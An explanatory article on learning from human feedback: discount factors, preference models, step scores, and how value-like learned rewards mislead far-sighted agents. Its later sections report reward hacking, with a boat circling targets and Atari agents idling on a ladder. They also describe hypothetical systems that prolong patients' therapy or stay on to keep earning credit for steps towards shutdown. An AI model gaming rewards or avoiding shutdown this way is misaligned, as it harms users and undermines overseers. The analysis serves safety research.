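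The team compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from a camera image. One of the researchers trained it in five behaviours. The robot learned each in under two minutes with COACH. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined simpler behaviours, and it tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

To show why, the trainer first taught the TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid key presses, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward. TAMER had treated the single press as a new, lower value for staying still, so its predicted value for staying still fell below the one for driving. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more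 likely to do so. The comparison is informal, with one expert trainer and no statistics, but the test with the ball isolates the cause well.

The same misreading may contribute to positive circuits. A model like TAMER's treats praise for an improvement as a lasting property of the action, so a far-sighted agent plans to collect that praise on every lap, although a real trainer would soon stop giving it.

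The advantage can't be the whole explanation, because it averages to zero over the actions an agent takes. A trainer who gave exactly A^π would reward and punish in equal measure, but 45 of Knox and Stone's 46 trainers did not. People seem to add some general encouragement. If they add the same amount for every action in a state, it has no effect on a myopic agent, which only ranks the actions, and it cancels out on average in COACH. Only a far-sighted agent in an episodic task gains by prolonging the episode to collect more of it. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines how this bias relates to a robot's appearance.

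*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to learn from raw pixels in the video game Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the feedback is based on the policy, the reward or the advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with all three kinds of feedback.

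*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of reward shaping, states that the main theoretical contribution of this research is the recognition that human feedback is not a reward in the usual sense. Knox later examined the same confusion between feedback and reward in preference comparisons, where people choose the better of two pieces of behaviour instead of pressing a key.

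## Language models trained on preferences and step scores

Having a person watch and press a key for each action is too slow for training a language model that has to answer questions on every subject, so developers ask people to compare finished answers instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. Finally, the language model writes answers to new prompts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps the model close to the one it started as, called the reference model. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts in the second step and 31,000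 in the third.

### Counting tokens or counting turns

Two published accounts give different values for the discount factor in this training, and both are right because they count steps differently. Lambert writes that developers usually set γ to 1. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) write in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the same kind of training in effect sets it to 0.

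A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token counts as an action, a 500-token answer is an episode of 500 steps, and the reward model's score arrives at the last step. At γ = 0.99, the first token would receive less than 1% of that score. At γ = 1, every token receives the full score, so training treats the tokens as parts of one action. Lambert gives this as the reason for setting γ to 1.

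Knox and colleagues count each whole answer as an action. In a conversation, the user replies and the model answers again, but training adjusts each answer only by its own score, regardless of the user's next message or the quality of the model's next answer. This amounts to myopic training between turns, with γ = 0. Lambert describes the same arrangement, in which prompts come from a fixed dataset and the model's answer doesn't determine the next prompt. The model is therefore trained as a far-sighted agent only within each answer.

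Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form but doesn't name the country. The model can guess the country or ask. Judged alone, the guess is worth 0.6 and the question 0.4. The next answer will be worth 0.3 after a guess and 1 after the question. Asking is better at any γ above about 0.29. But at γ = 0 between turns, the model learns to guess unless the rater gives the question credit for the better answer it makes possible.

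In *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language models, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) describe a third way to count actions, which treats a whole multi-turn interaction as one action. There is then no later action to discount, so every turn receives the same credit for the final result, as it would at γ = 1.

| What counts as one action | Usual discount factor | Who or what accounts for later turns |
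|---|---|---|
| A token | 1 within the answer | the source of the score for the finished answer |
| A whole answer | 0 between answers in preference training | the rater |
| A whole answer, in training for long tasks | a setting the developer chooses | the learner, if γ is above 0 |
| A whole interaction | in effect 1 | the learner, from the final result |

### What a preference measures

To train a reward model, a developer has to assume something about how people choose. In the general setting that Knox and colleagues study, a person sees two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour of equal length. The usual assumption is that the person adds up the rewards within each segment, its partial return, and tends to prefer the larger sum:

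P(first preferred) = logistic(Σr over the first segment − Σr over the second),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ) turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal sums give a probability of one half.

Knox and colleagues defend a different assumption, that people judge how far each segment departs from the best possible behaviour. The regret of a segment is the sum of its negated advantages, so the formula becomes

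P(first preferred) = logistic(ΣA* over the first segment − ΣA* over the second).

If the environment has no randomness and no discounting, the regret of a segment equals

V*(first state) − [Σr + V*(last state)].

The rewards are thus only one part of what the person weighs. The places where the segment starts and ends count too.

Their example is a task in which every step has a reward of −1. Each of two segments lasts two steps, so both have a partial return of −2, and the first formula predicts that people will choose between them at random. But one segment follows the best route and has a regret of 0, while the other ends two steps further from the goal than it began. Its regret is 4, for the two wasted steps and the two needed to undo them. The second formula gives the better segment about a 98% chance of being chosen. The two formulas agree if both segments start in the same state and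 run to the end of a task without randomness, because any difference in regret then comes entirely from the rewards.

In both formulas, a program fits a function g of single steps so that its sums predict the preferences. A developer who assumes people judge by partial returns calls g a reward. If people actually judge by regret, the same function is an estimate of the advantage A*.

In a 2022 study, Knox and his colleagues found that the regret formula predicted human preferences better and needed fewer of them. The study used a delivery game on a grid, where people can easily see which way the goal lies. It is less clear whether people who rate a chatbot's answers look ahead in the same way, because they would have to imagine the rest of the conversation.

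### When the mistake is harmless

Treating an exact A* as a reward does no harm, because it leads to the same best actions at every discount factor. Knox and colleagues use this to explain why preference training works so well for chatbots even though it ignores later turns. If raters judge by regret, their preferences already reflect how an answer affects the rest of the conversation, so a myopic learner doesn't need to look ahead. This reading changes what the score means but not the program developers run.

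The choice of γ is hard to justify under the usual reading. When each segment is a single answer, its reward is multiplied by γ⁰ = 1, so the program learns the same reward function whatever discount factor the developer intends. But the best behaviour for that reward function often depends on the discount factor.

Even perfect preference data leave part of the score undetermined. Adding the same constant to every step in two segments of equal length raises both sums equally, so it doesn't change the predicted preference. For two answers to the same prompt, any number that depends only on the prompt also cancels out. The reward model could therefore have learned A*, Q*, or A* plus an arbitrary bonus for each prompt, and we couldn't tell which from the comparisons. A language model trained on this reward with γ = 0 between turns makes the same choices in all three cases. At a higher discount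 factor, it could learn to steer the user towards prompts with a large bonus.

A corridor shows how much damage a constant can do. Each step costs 1 and the agent walks towards the goal or away from it, so the true advantage is 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back. Suppose the learned function is too high by 1.5 everywhere. A step forward now earns 1.5 and a step back −0.5, so going back and forth earns 1 per lap. A myopic agent still walks to the goal, because 1.5 is more than −0.5. An agent one step from the goal compares the 1.5 for finishing with

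−0.5 + 1.5γ + 1.5γ²

for stepping back, returning and then finishing. The detour is better if γ is above about 0.76, and since the agent faces the same choice each time it returns, it never finishes.

### Experiments with learned advantages

Knox and colleagues tested these effects on small grids, with all the preferences generated by a program from the regret formula. The experiments therefore show what follows if people judge by regret, but don't test whether they do. For each learned function, the team compared two agents. The greedy agent took the action with the highest learned value. The other agent treated the learned function as a reward and maximized its return at a discount factor of 0.999.

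The two agents should behave identically if the best action in every state has a learned value of 0. The team enforced this on 90 grids by subtracting each state's highest value, and found no difference in performance. They predicted that, without this correction, the agent that maximizes its return would never end the episode if the learned function contained a loop with positive total reward, and would end it if every loop lost reward. Either behavior could help or hurt, depending on whether the task calls for ending the episode.

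Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests, combining the 90 grids with 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, segments of one or two steps, and preferences with and without random errors. The two agents differed in 75 tests, and the loops correctly predicted the better agent in 73 of those. In the remaining two, both agents were close to optimal. The agents didn't differ in the other 1,005 tests, which supports the view that the mistake is often harmless. But the researchers couldn't say when a learned function will contain a positive circuit, so a developer can't rely on the mistake being harmless.

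One partial remedy is to add segments to the data that continue after the episode has ended, with every further step earning 0. These steps give the learned function a fixed zero, and on 30 grids they moved the highest value in each state significantly closer to zero. According to the main text, agents that treated the function as a reward performed poorly without the added steps, while greedy agents were not noticeably affected. One figure caption reverses these effects. Many earlier projects avoided the problem by giving every episode the same length, so an agent gained nothing by prolonging or shortening it.

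A learned advantage can also speed up learning when used as the reward. On 100 grids, with 100,000 error-free preferences for each, agents learned faster from the learned advantage than from the original reward, and fastest from the exact advantage. Knox and colleagues still recommend the greedy agent because it needs no further training.

That recommendation is hard to follow literally with language models, because no program can score every possible answer and pick the best. Developers instead use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes high-scoring answers token by token. Knox and colleagues take no position on this method, which they regard as a way of finding the best single action. They see reasons to learn a true reward and use it across turns, because it might remain valid when users behave differently and the model could learn from consequences that raters failed to foresee.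 But fitting a reward under the regret formula is difficult, because the program must re-estimate the best behaviour each time the reward changes.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

For mathematics and programming, developers can often check the final answer automatically, without a rater. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the spread of the rewards. Every token in an attempt then receives the same credit, including tokens in a useless detour before a correct answer. With enough attempts, useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so training identifies these steps by comparing attempts, whereas a rater would have pointed them out directly. If all attempts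 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) says this score should measure how much the step changes the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. If that chance is 30% before a step and 50% after it, the step scores 0.2. This score is an advantage, calculated on the assumption that a particular policy will finish the solution. The paper calls this policy the prover and argues that it should be a different model from the one in training.

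A useful prover succeeds after good steps and fails after bad ones. A prover that solves the problem from any starting point gives every step a score near 0, and so does one that always fails. *Rewarding Progress* reports that a prover weaker than the model in training can still improve that model substantially. When a program used these step scores to search among candidate solutions, its answers were over 8% more accurate than when it used a model that scored only final answers, and it used computing time 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently.

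The foresight in these scores comes from the observed outcomes of the prover's attempts, and the scoring model then predicts the scores for new steps. Nobody has to know the right solution path, but someone must be able to recognize a correct answer. The scores are also limited by the prover's ability, so a step that opens up a solution the prover can't complete still gets a low score.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives step scores from an agent that has already been through reinforcement learning, without training a separate scoring model. The idea rests on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each action the probability

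π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(A*(s,a)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model and A* includes the cost of the penalty. Rearranging gives

A*(s,a) = β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)].

If training doubled the probability of an action, for example, its advantage is 0.69β. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* calls this quantity the progress advantage and proves that the relation also holds in environments with randomness. Using this score to choose among several complete attempts raised success rates more than using the model's confidence, pre-trained reward models, or even process reward models made for the task.

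Here the foresight comes from the learner's own credit assignment. Training on outcomes changed the model's probabilities, and the formula recovers the learned advantages from them. The equation holds for a policy that is optimal under the penalty. If training stopped before that point, the scores are estimates, and an action that training undervalued still gets a low score.

### Choosing a discount factor between turns

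An agent that books flights or repairs software works through dozens of turns, writing a command and reading the result in each. With so many turns, the choice of discount factor between them matters, and recent experiments have found different best values.

Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model is told whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is to halve the remaining range each time, which takes at most six guesses. Agents trained with lower discount factors used fewer turns. In the published examples, an agent with γ = 0.9 discovered the halving strategy, while one with γ = 0.999 repeated an earlier guess and used all ten turns without finding the number.

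At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.59 on the sixth guess and 0.39 on the tenth. At γ = 0.999, it is worth 0.995 and 0.991. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agent with γ = 0.999 had too little incentive to finish early. This can't fully explain its failure, because the halving strategy always succeeds within ten turns and so is among the best strategies even without discounting. The lower discount factor seems to have helped the other agent find a strategy that also earns the highest undiscounted reward.

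Methods that treat the whole interaction as one action can't use this incentive. Liu and colleagues note that developers who want short solutions from GRPO adjust the maximum number of turns instead. Another way is to penalize turns directly in the reward. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) did this for an agent that answers questions by searching for information. With a weight of 0.1 on the search penalty, training was stable and the agent learned to avoid unnecessary searches. Without the penalty, it searched erratically and too often, and with a weight of 0.3 it gave fewer correct answers. An engineer has to find the right weight by experiment, because a search that looks unnecessary may find the answer.

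Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, trained a model that solves mathematical problems by writing and running code. They count each turn as an action and give it the discounted sum of the rewards from that turn on. A correct final answer earns 1, and a turn with a formatting error loses 0.1. If an attempt fails, a program measures how closely its code resembles the code from successful attempts at the same problem, and awards up to 0.5 for the similarity. This similarity is a rough measure of progress, available only if at least one attempt succeeded.

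The average score over five sets of problems was 51.3%, compared with 49.8% for GRPO. Ding and colleagues write that the right discount factor is crucial to their method's success. But their agent had at most three turns, so even γ = 0.9 leaves the first turn with 81% of the final reward. The choice of discount factor should matter far more in a task with thirty turns.

### A test with long tasks

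In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study long tasks. They trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications where each task has automatic checks on the final result. For example, a user might ask the agent to move a wake-up alarm to 6:00 and switch off the alarms called Gym and Work. Three checks then determine whether the agent succeeded.

ProCredit runs these checks after every turn during training. If Φ is the fraction that pass, each turn earns

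0.5 × (Φ after the turn − Φ before it),

and complete success earns a further 1 at the end. This is potential-based shaping with a discount factor of 1 in the shaping term, except that Ma and colleagues keep the potential of the final state instead of setting it to zero. An attempt that changes the wake-up time and switches off Gym therefore scores 0.33 in total, while one that only reads the list of alarms scores 0. With a final potential of zero, both would have had the same total.

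Keeping the final potential preserves the best policies if some policy can complete the task every time. If none can, the agent may give up a chance of success for partial progress. With three checks, an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five and passes no checks in the others averages 0.3, while an agent that always passes two checks but never the third scores 0.33.

ProCredit gives each turn credit in two ways. It compares the total score of the turn's attempt with the scores of other attempts at the same task, and it adds up the rewards from that turn onwards. Only the second calculation involves discounting. Ma and colleagues used ProCredit to train models of three sizes with γ = 1 and γ = 0.95, three times each. They did the same with GiGPO, which uses the same progress rewards but compares turns at which the same checks have passed. The table shows the average percentage of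 test tasks completed in applications that also appeared in training.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |
| GiGPO, γ = 1 | 64.7 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | 64.5 | 69.8 | 57.0 |

Discounting lowered ProCredit's score by 3 points with the smallest model and by more than 13 with the largest. The two larger models scored lower with discounted ProCredit than with GRPO. With discounting, the largest model's scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 7.4 points), but discounting lowered the score at every model size.

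Ma and colleagues call the cause a length tax. An extra turn that changes nothing delays every later reward by a turn, so at γ = 0.95 those rewards add 5% less to the credit of earlier turns. They checked this on groups of attempts that had all succeeded. With discounting, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in over 90% of the groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, the shortest attempt had the highest average in only 5% to 16% of the groups.

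The agents therefore learned to use fewer turns, cutting some they needed. With the 9-billion-parameter model, discounting shortened the average attempt at a hard task from 31 turns to 24 and lowered the success rate from 19.4% to 9.8%. Success also fell from 78.7% to 64.8% on medium tasks and from 95.2% to 88.6% on easy ones. Ma and colleagues describe easy tasks as almost unaffected, which is true of the smallest model but not of this one.

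The progress rewards do not make a low discount factor safe. Shaping with the task discount can supply the foresight that the agent lacks, but the fraction of passed checks, Φ, is a poor substitute for V*. The agent has to read the list of alarms before it can change the right one, but reading changes no alarm and earns no immediate reward. V* would rise if the agent learned something useful from the list, whereas Φ stays at 0. All the credit for reading therefore comes from later turns, discounted by γ. In a successful attempt with five turns, that credit is 1.5 at γ = 1, about 1.27 at γ = 0.95, and 0 at γ = 0, so a myopic agent would have no reason to read the list before acting.

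Liu and colleagues' game and AppWorld also differ in what counts as good behaviour. A player who needs fewer guesses has played better, so a task discount below 1 fits the goal of the game. An AppWorld agent succeeds if it completes the task within 50 turns, however many it uses, so the task discount is 1. An agent discount of 0.95 has an effective horizon of 20 turns, fewer than the average hard task requires. Ma and colleagues also tried discounting only the groups in which every attempt had succeeded, where a shorter attempt is arguably better. The smallest model did as well as it had without discounting, but the two larger models scored over 4 points lower.

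*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests how often per-turn rewards should arrive. Ma and colleagues cite it for the view that discounting doesn't fit methods that compare groups of whole attempts. Their own method compares attempts by their undiscounted total rewards, so if rewards within an attempt are discounted, credit within attempts and credit between attempts are based on different objectives.

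At γ = 1, progress rewards no longer have to replace the agent's foresight, but they still help it assign credit. When Ma and colleagues added the final progress to each attempt's score and gave all turns equal credit, the smallest model completed 65.4% of the tasks, slightly fewer than with GRPO. Progress rewards improved on GRPO only when the turn that made the progress received the credit. They also let the model learn from failed attempts. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but in 55% of such groups for the smallest model, the attempts differed in progress.

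The advantage over the best outcome-only method shrank from about 4 points with the smallest model to almost nothing with the largest. Larger models fail less often, so credit for partial progress helps them less. The benefit also depends on the checks someone wrote for the task. If all of them pass only on the last turn, every turn in an attempt gets the same credit and the method reduces to comparing total scores. A developer could instead ask the language model to estimate its own progress, but Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which agents rewarded for such predictions got better at predicting but did not complete more tasks.

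## A value-like reward given to a far-sighted agent

ProCredit rewards a turn for raising the fraction of checks that pass. If it instead rewarded every turn with the current fraction, an agent that had passed two of three checks could collect 0.67 on every further turn, and would do best to put off the last check as long as possible. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this type of reward, given for being in a promising state, and show how badly a far-sighted agent can behave with it.

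They distinguish terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which the person wants as a means to something else. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy the taste, or may dislike it and want to stay healthy. An assistant that sees only the choice can't tell which. If it wrongly assumes that the person likes vegetables, it will cook more of them, when the person would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

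### Mixing reward with value

Let r be the true reward, which expresses the person's terminal goals, and let r̂ be the proxy reward that the agent receives in training. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates reward and value if

c × r̂(s) + k = (1−β) × r(s) + β × V*(s)

in every state s, for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. They call β the degree of conflation. With β near 0, the proxy is almost the true reward, and with β = 1 it is V* itself. The numbers c and k allow for rescaling and constant offsets, which don't affect the best policy in an endless task.

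The agent in this analysis maximizes its average reward over unlimited time. The undiscounted sum of rewards would be infinite, so V* here is the sum of how far each future reward lies above or below r*, the best average that any policy can reach. Only differences in value between states matter, so the value of one state can be set to 0.

### Three states

Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

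- In the common state, the reward is 0. Moving takes the agent to the middle state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- In the middle state, which is the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. Moving always leads to the goal.
- In the goal state, the reward is M, a large number. Either action takes the agent back to the common state.

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state, then spends one step in the middle and one at the goal. Each round therefore takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, an average of 0.186 per step, which is the highest any policy can achieve.

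If the proxy reward is 1 in the middle state and correct everywhere else, an agent that completes a round earns 21, or 0.206 per step, while an agent that stops in the middle state earns 1 at every step.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0.206 | 0.186 |
| Move to the middle state and stay there | 1 | −1 |

The optimal policy under the proxy receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the lowest in any state, so it is the worst possible policy. The proxy gives the goal twenty times as much reward as the middle state, but the agent can spend all of its time in the middle state and less than 1% of it at the goal. Any proxy reward above 0.198 in the middle state makes the agent stop there.

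The values of the three states show how little conflation this takes.

| State | True reward r | Value V* |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 18.63 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.81 |

The middle state has a high value because the goal is one step away. Mixing in V* with β = 0.061 raises the proxy reward there from −1 to 0.198. This is enough to make the agent stop, even though the proxy is still almost 94% true reward. The proxy reward of 1 corresponds to a β of about 0.10. For a large M and a small ε, the critical degree is roughly ε + 1/M, which approaches zero as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to reach again.

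Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy with the highest average proxy reward has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof requires ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², which for β = 0.1 means M above 900. These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary, as the example with M = 20 shows.

An agent that stays in the middle state collects a reward at every step for a later outcome that it keeps postponing. The advantage A*, which Knox and colleagues found harmless as a reward, avoids this because it rewards a step only for the change in value. In this example it gives 0 for moving on from the middle state and −1.19 for staying.

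### How preference learning arrives at V*

No designer has to write V* into the reward for this to happen. Marklund and colleagues show that a standard way of learning rewards from comparisons can produce it, if people judge in a certain way. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, had proposed that a person who compares two stretches of behaviour scores each one by its bootstrapped return,

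Σr + V(last state),

where V is the person's own estimate of what will follow. The difference between the scores sets the probability of each choice, as in the formulas for partial return and regret. A chess player who cares only about winning will prefer a sequence of moves that captures the opponent's queen, because the position at the end of it promises a win.

Theorem 2 covers comparisons between two single steps from the same state s₀, one to s₁ and the other to s₂. The person scores these steps as r(s₀) + V(s₁) and r(s₀) + V(s₂). The first term cancels, so the choice depends only on V(s₁) − V(s₂). The learning method assumes that people add up rewards, including the reward of the state where a step ends, so it models the same choice using r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₂). With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states directly or through a chain, the method fits the choices perfectly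 by setting r̂ equal to V plus a constant, instead of recovering the true reward r.

In the three-state example, two comparisons are enough to link the states. In the common state, the person compares moving to the middle state with staying. In the middle state, the person compares moving to the goal with staying. Someone whose estimates equal V* almost always prefers moving to the middle state, and prefers moving from there to the goal in about 77% of comparisons, because the values differ by 1.19. The typical answer is therefore correct in both states, but the learned reward still makes a far-sighted agent stop in the middle state.

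By Theorem 3, this happens for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M is greater than (1+ε+ε²)/(1−ε²). Any M above about 1.01 is enough when ε = 0.01, and any M above about 2.33 is enough when ε = 0.5, even though the agent could then spend a quarter of its time at the goal. The goal doesn't have to be rare when the proxy is V* itself.

The result assumes unlimited data, but the agent can be trapped without it. A person with these values would choose the common state over the middle one about once in 120 million comparisons, so no real dataset could accurately measure a difference of 18.63. But if the method learns the difference between the middle state and the goal correctly, any learned difference above 0.012 between the common and middle states is enough to trap the agent. For longer stretches of behaviour, Marklund and colleagues expect the method to learn some mixture of r and V*, with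 the same severe result, but they don't prove it.

The regret formula of Knox and colleagues gives the same preference probabilities as the bootstrapped return in Theorem 2 if the two segments start in the same state and the environment has no randomness, because the value of the starting state cancels. Marklund and colleagues' program gives each state a score, and the only state scores that fit these preferences are V* plus a constant. A program that scores actions could fit the same preferences with A*, which is a safe reward, although the comparisons would still leave an arbitrary constant in each state. Whether the learned reward is safe can therefore depend on whether the program scores states or actions, a technical choice that has nothing to do with the annotators.

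### The same function at a discount factor of 0

Marklund and colleagues consider only average reward, but the example turns out quite differently for a myopic agent (γ = 0) when each action earns the V* of the state it leads to.

In the common state, moving reaches the middle state one time in a hundred, so it earns 0.01 × 18.63 = 0.186 on average, while staying earns 0. In the middle state, moving earns 19.81 and staying 18.63. At the goal, both actions lead back to the common state and earn 0. The agent therefore moves in the common and middle states and reaches the best possible true average of 0.186.

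This works because the optimal action value in this setting is

Q*(s,a) = r(s) − r* + expected value of V*(s′).

The first two terms are the same for every action in a state, so ranking actions by the value of the next state gives the same order as ranking them by Q*. If the true reward also depended on the action, the designer would have to add that reward to the score. The score must also use the value of the next state, not the current one. A myopic agent rewarded with the V* of its current state would be indifferent between all actions, because none of them changes that state.

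The agent stops behaving well at a surprisingly low discount factor. In the middle state, moving on earns 1.19 more at once than staying does. An agent that stays instead earns a further 18.63 at each later step, which is worth 18.63 × γ/(1−γ) in total. That exceeds 1.19 as soon as γ is above about 0.06. (An agent that moves on will also return to the middle state one day, but at so low a discount factor this adds almost nothing.)

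The true reward, by contrast, doesn't work for a myopic agent. If each action earns the r of the state it leads to, such an agent never leaves the common state, because leaving immediately earns −1. An agent leaves only if −1 + 20γ is positive, which requires γ above 0.05.

| Agent discount | Trained on r | True average | Trained on V* | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays in the common state | 0 | always moves | 0.186 |
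| 0.5 | always moves | 0.186 | stops in the middle state | −1 |
| 0.99 | always moves | 0.186 | stops in the middle state | −1 |

With these numbers, both rewards lead to the right behaviour only for discount factors between 0.05 and 0.06. The myopic agent needs the information about future rewards in V* to accept a penalty of 1. A far-sighted agent would have accepted that penalty anyway, and it treats the same values as rewards to accumulate.

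### Where the conditions hold

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make a task vulnerable to slight conflation. First, it has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often. Second, it has high-value states that the agent can visit often, although their reward is well below average. The maze with four junctions lacks the second property, since the agent can't linger at a junction or return to one. A far-sighted agent in that maze would still walk to the goal if each step earned its own reward plus the V* of the next junction.

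A boat-racing game that OpenAI described in 2016 has something like the second property. The designers wanted the boat to finish laps quickly but rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly.

The paper adds two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who learn to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the system's reward comes from comparisons between transcripts of good therapy, a short abstention probably earns something, because it is a step towards a cure. A cured patient stops coming, so the system earns more by having patients repeat short abstentions forever. In the second case, a person wants the system to shut down. If the reward gives credit for steps towards shutdown, the system has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. In the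 usual argument about shutdown, by contrast, a system avoids it because it can't reach its goals once it is off.

### The evidence from Atari games

As evidence beyond their own example, Marklund and colleagues cite *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without access to the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and a neural network learned a reward from up to 6,800 comparisons. The agents had a discount factor of 0.99. They were not told when a game ended, so they faced one continuous task, like the agent in the three-state example.

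In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The later version of the paper, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), adds that a video shows a high learned reward as the agent climbs. In Private Eye, an agent walked back and forth beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, and collected learned reward without catching him. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the network also rewarded near misses. Marklund and colleagues treat rewarding near misses as a separate error.

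Both failures fit the pattern, but they may have a different cause from the one in Theorem 2. They come from an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a trained reward network and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The frozen networks probably came from runs in which a program compared the clips by their game scores, because Ibarz and colleagues chose each network from the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human annotators. Such a program counts only the points scored within each clip, so it can't confuse reward with value as people might. Ibarz and colleagues instead blame imprecise timing. A preference applies to a whole clip, so the network may well have assigned reward to the moments just before the points arrived. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) attributes the ladder example to human choices in an earlier experiment.

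The Atari study provides more direct evidence. Its annotators were told to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Beamrider, however, the agent played better when trained on human comparisons than on the program's, probably because the annotators' foresight helped it learn.

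These results don't measure how common the failure is. Theorem 1 applies to one constructed example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also concede that their definition is probably too strict for real tasks, because a learned reward is unlikely to be the same mixture of r and V* in every state. The Atari rewards are value-like only in a loose sense, and nobody has calculated a β for them.

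### Separating reward from value

Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions to the comparisons, a reward r and a value V, and training the agent on r alone. They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 25-square grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on the other corners. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger values made learning slower, while comparing only paths that end in the same square made it faster, because V then cancels out.

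The comparisons in Theorem 2 contain no information about r, which cancels from all of them, so a developer would need to collect other kinds of comparisons to use this remedy. Marklund and colleagues also doubt that anyone can separate the two functions perfectly, and even a small amount of leftover V* can be ruinous in a task like theirs.

Continued feedback is another defence. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation of the learned reward only when the reward network was frozen. When annotation continued during training, the exploit was marked as bad in new comparisons soon after the agent began using it, though performance sometimes dropped for a while first.

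A developer could also train a myopic agent on the value-like reward without separating out the underlying reward. That agent's foresight is only as good as the annotator's. If the annotator believes that the robot can walk through the wall, a myopic robot heads for the wrong corner, whereas a far-sighted one trained on the recovered reward can find out that the wall is solid.

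## The dispute over training on approval

Some AI safety researchers accept that a myopic agent's foresight is limited to that of its overseer, because myopic training also keeps the agent from learning to pursue results the overseer never approved. In 2020, several of them argued publicly over whether this tradeoff is worth it.

### Approval-directed agents

The idea comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Much of the work in his field is on how to give a capable agent the right goal, but he proposed an agent that instead follows a person's judgement of its actions. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he defines it as an agent that picks the action a with the highest V(a), which is how good its human operator would consider that action after reflection. This V rates actions, so it corresponds to the action value Q*, not the state value V*. In a longer account, Christiano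 calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating.

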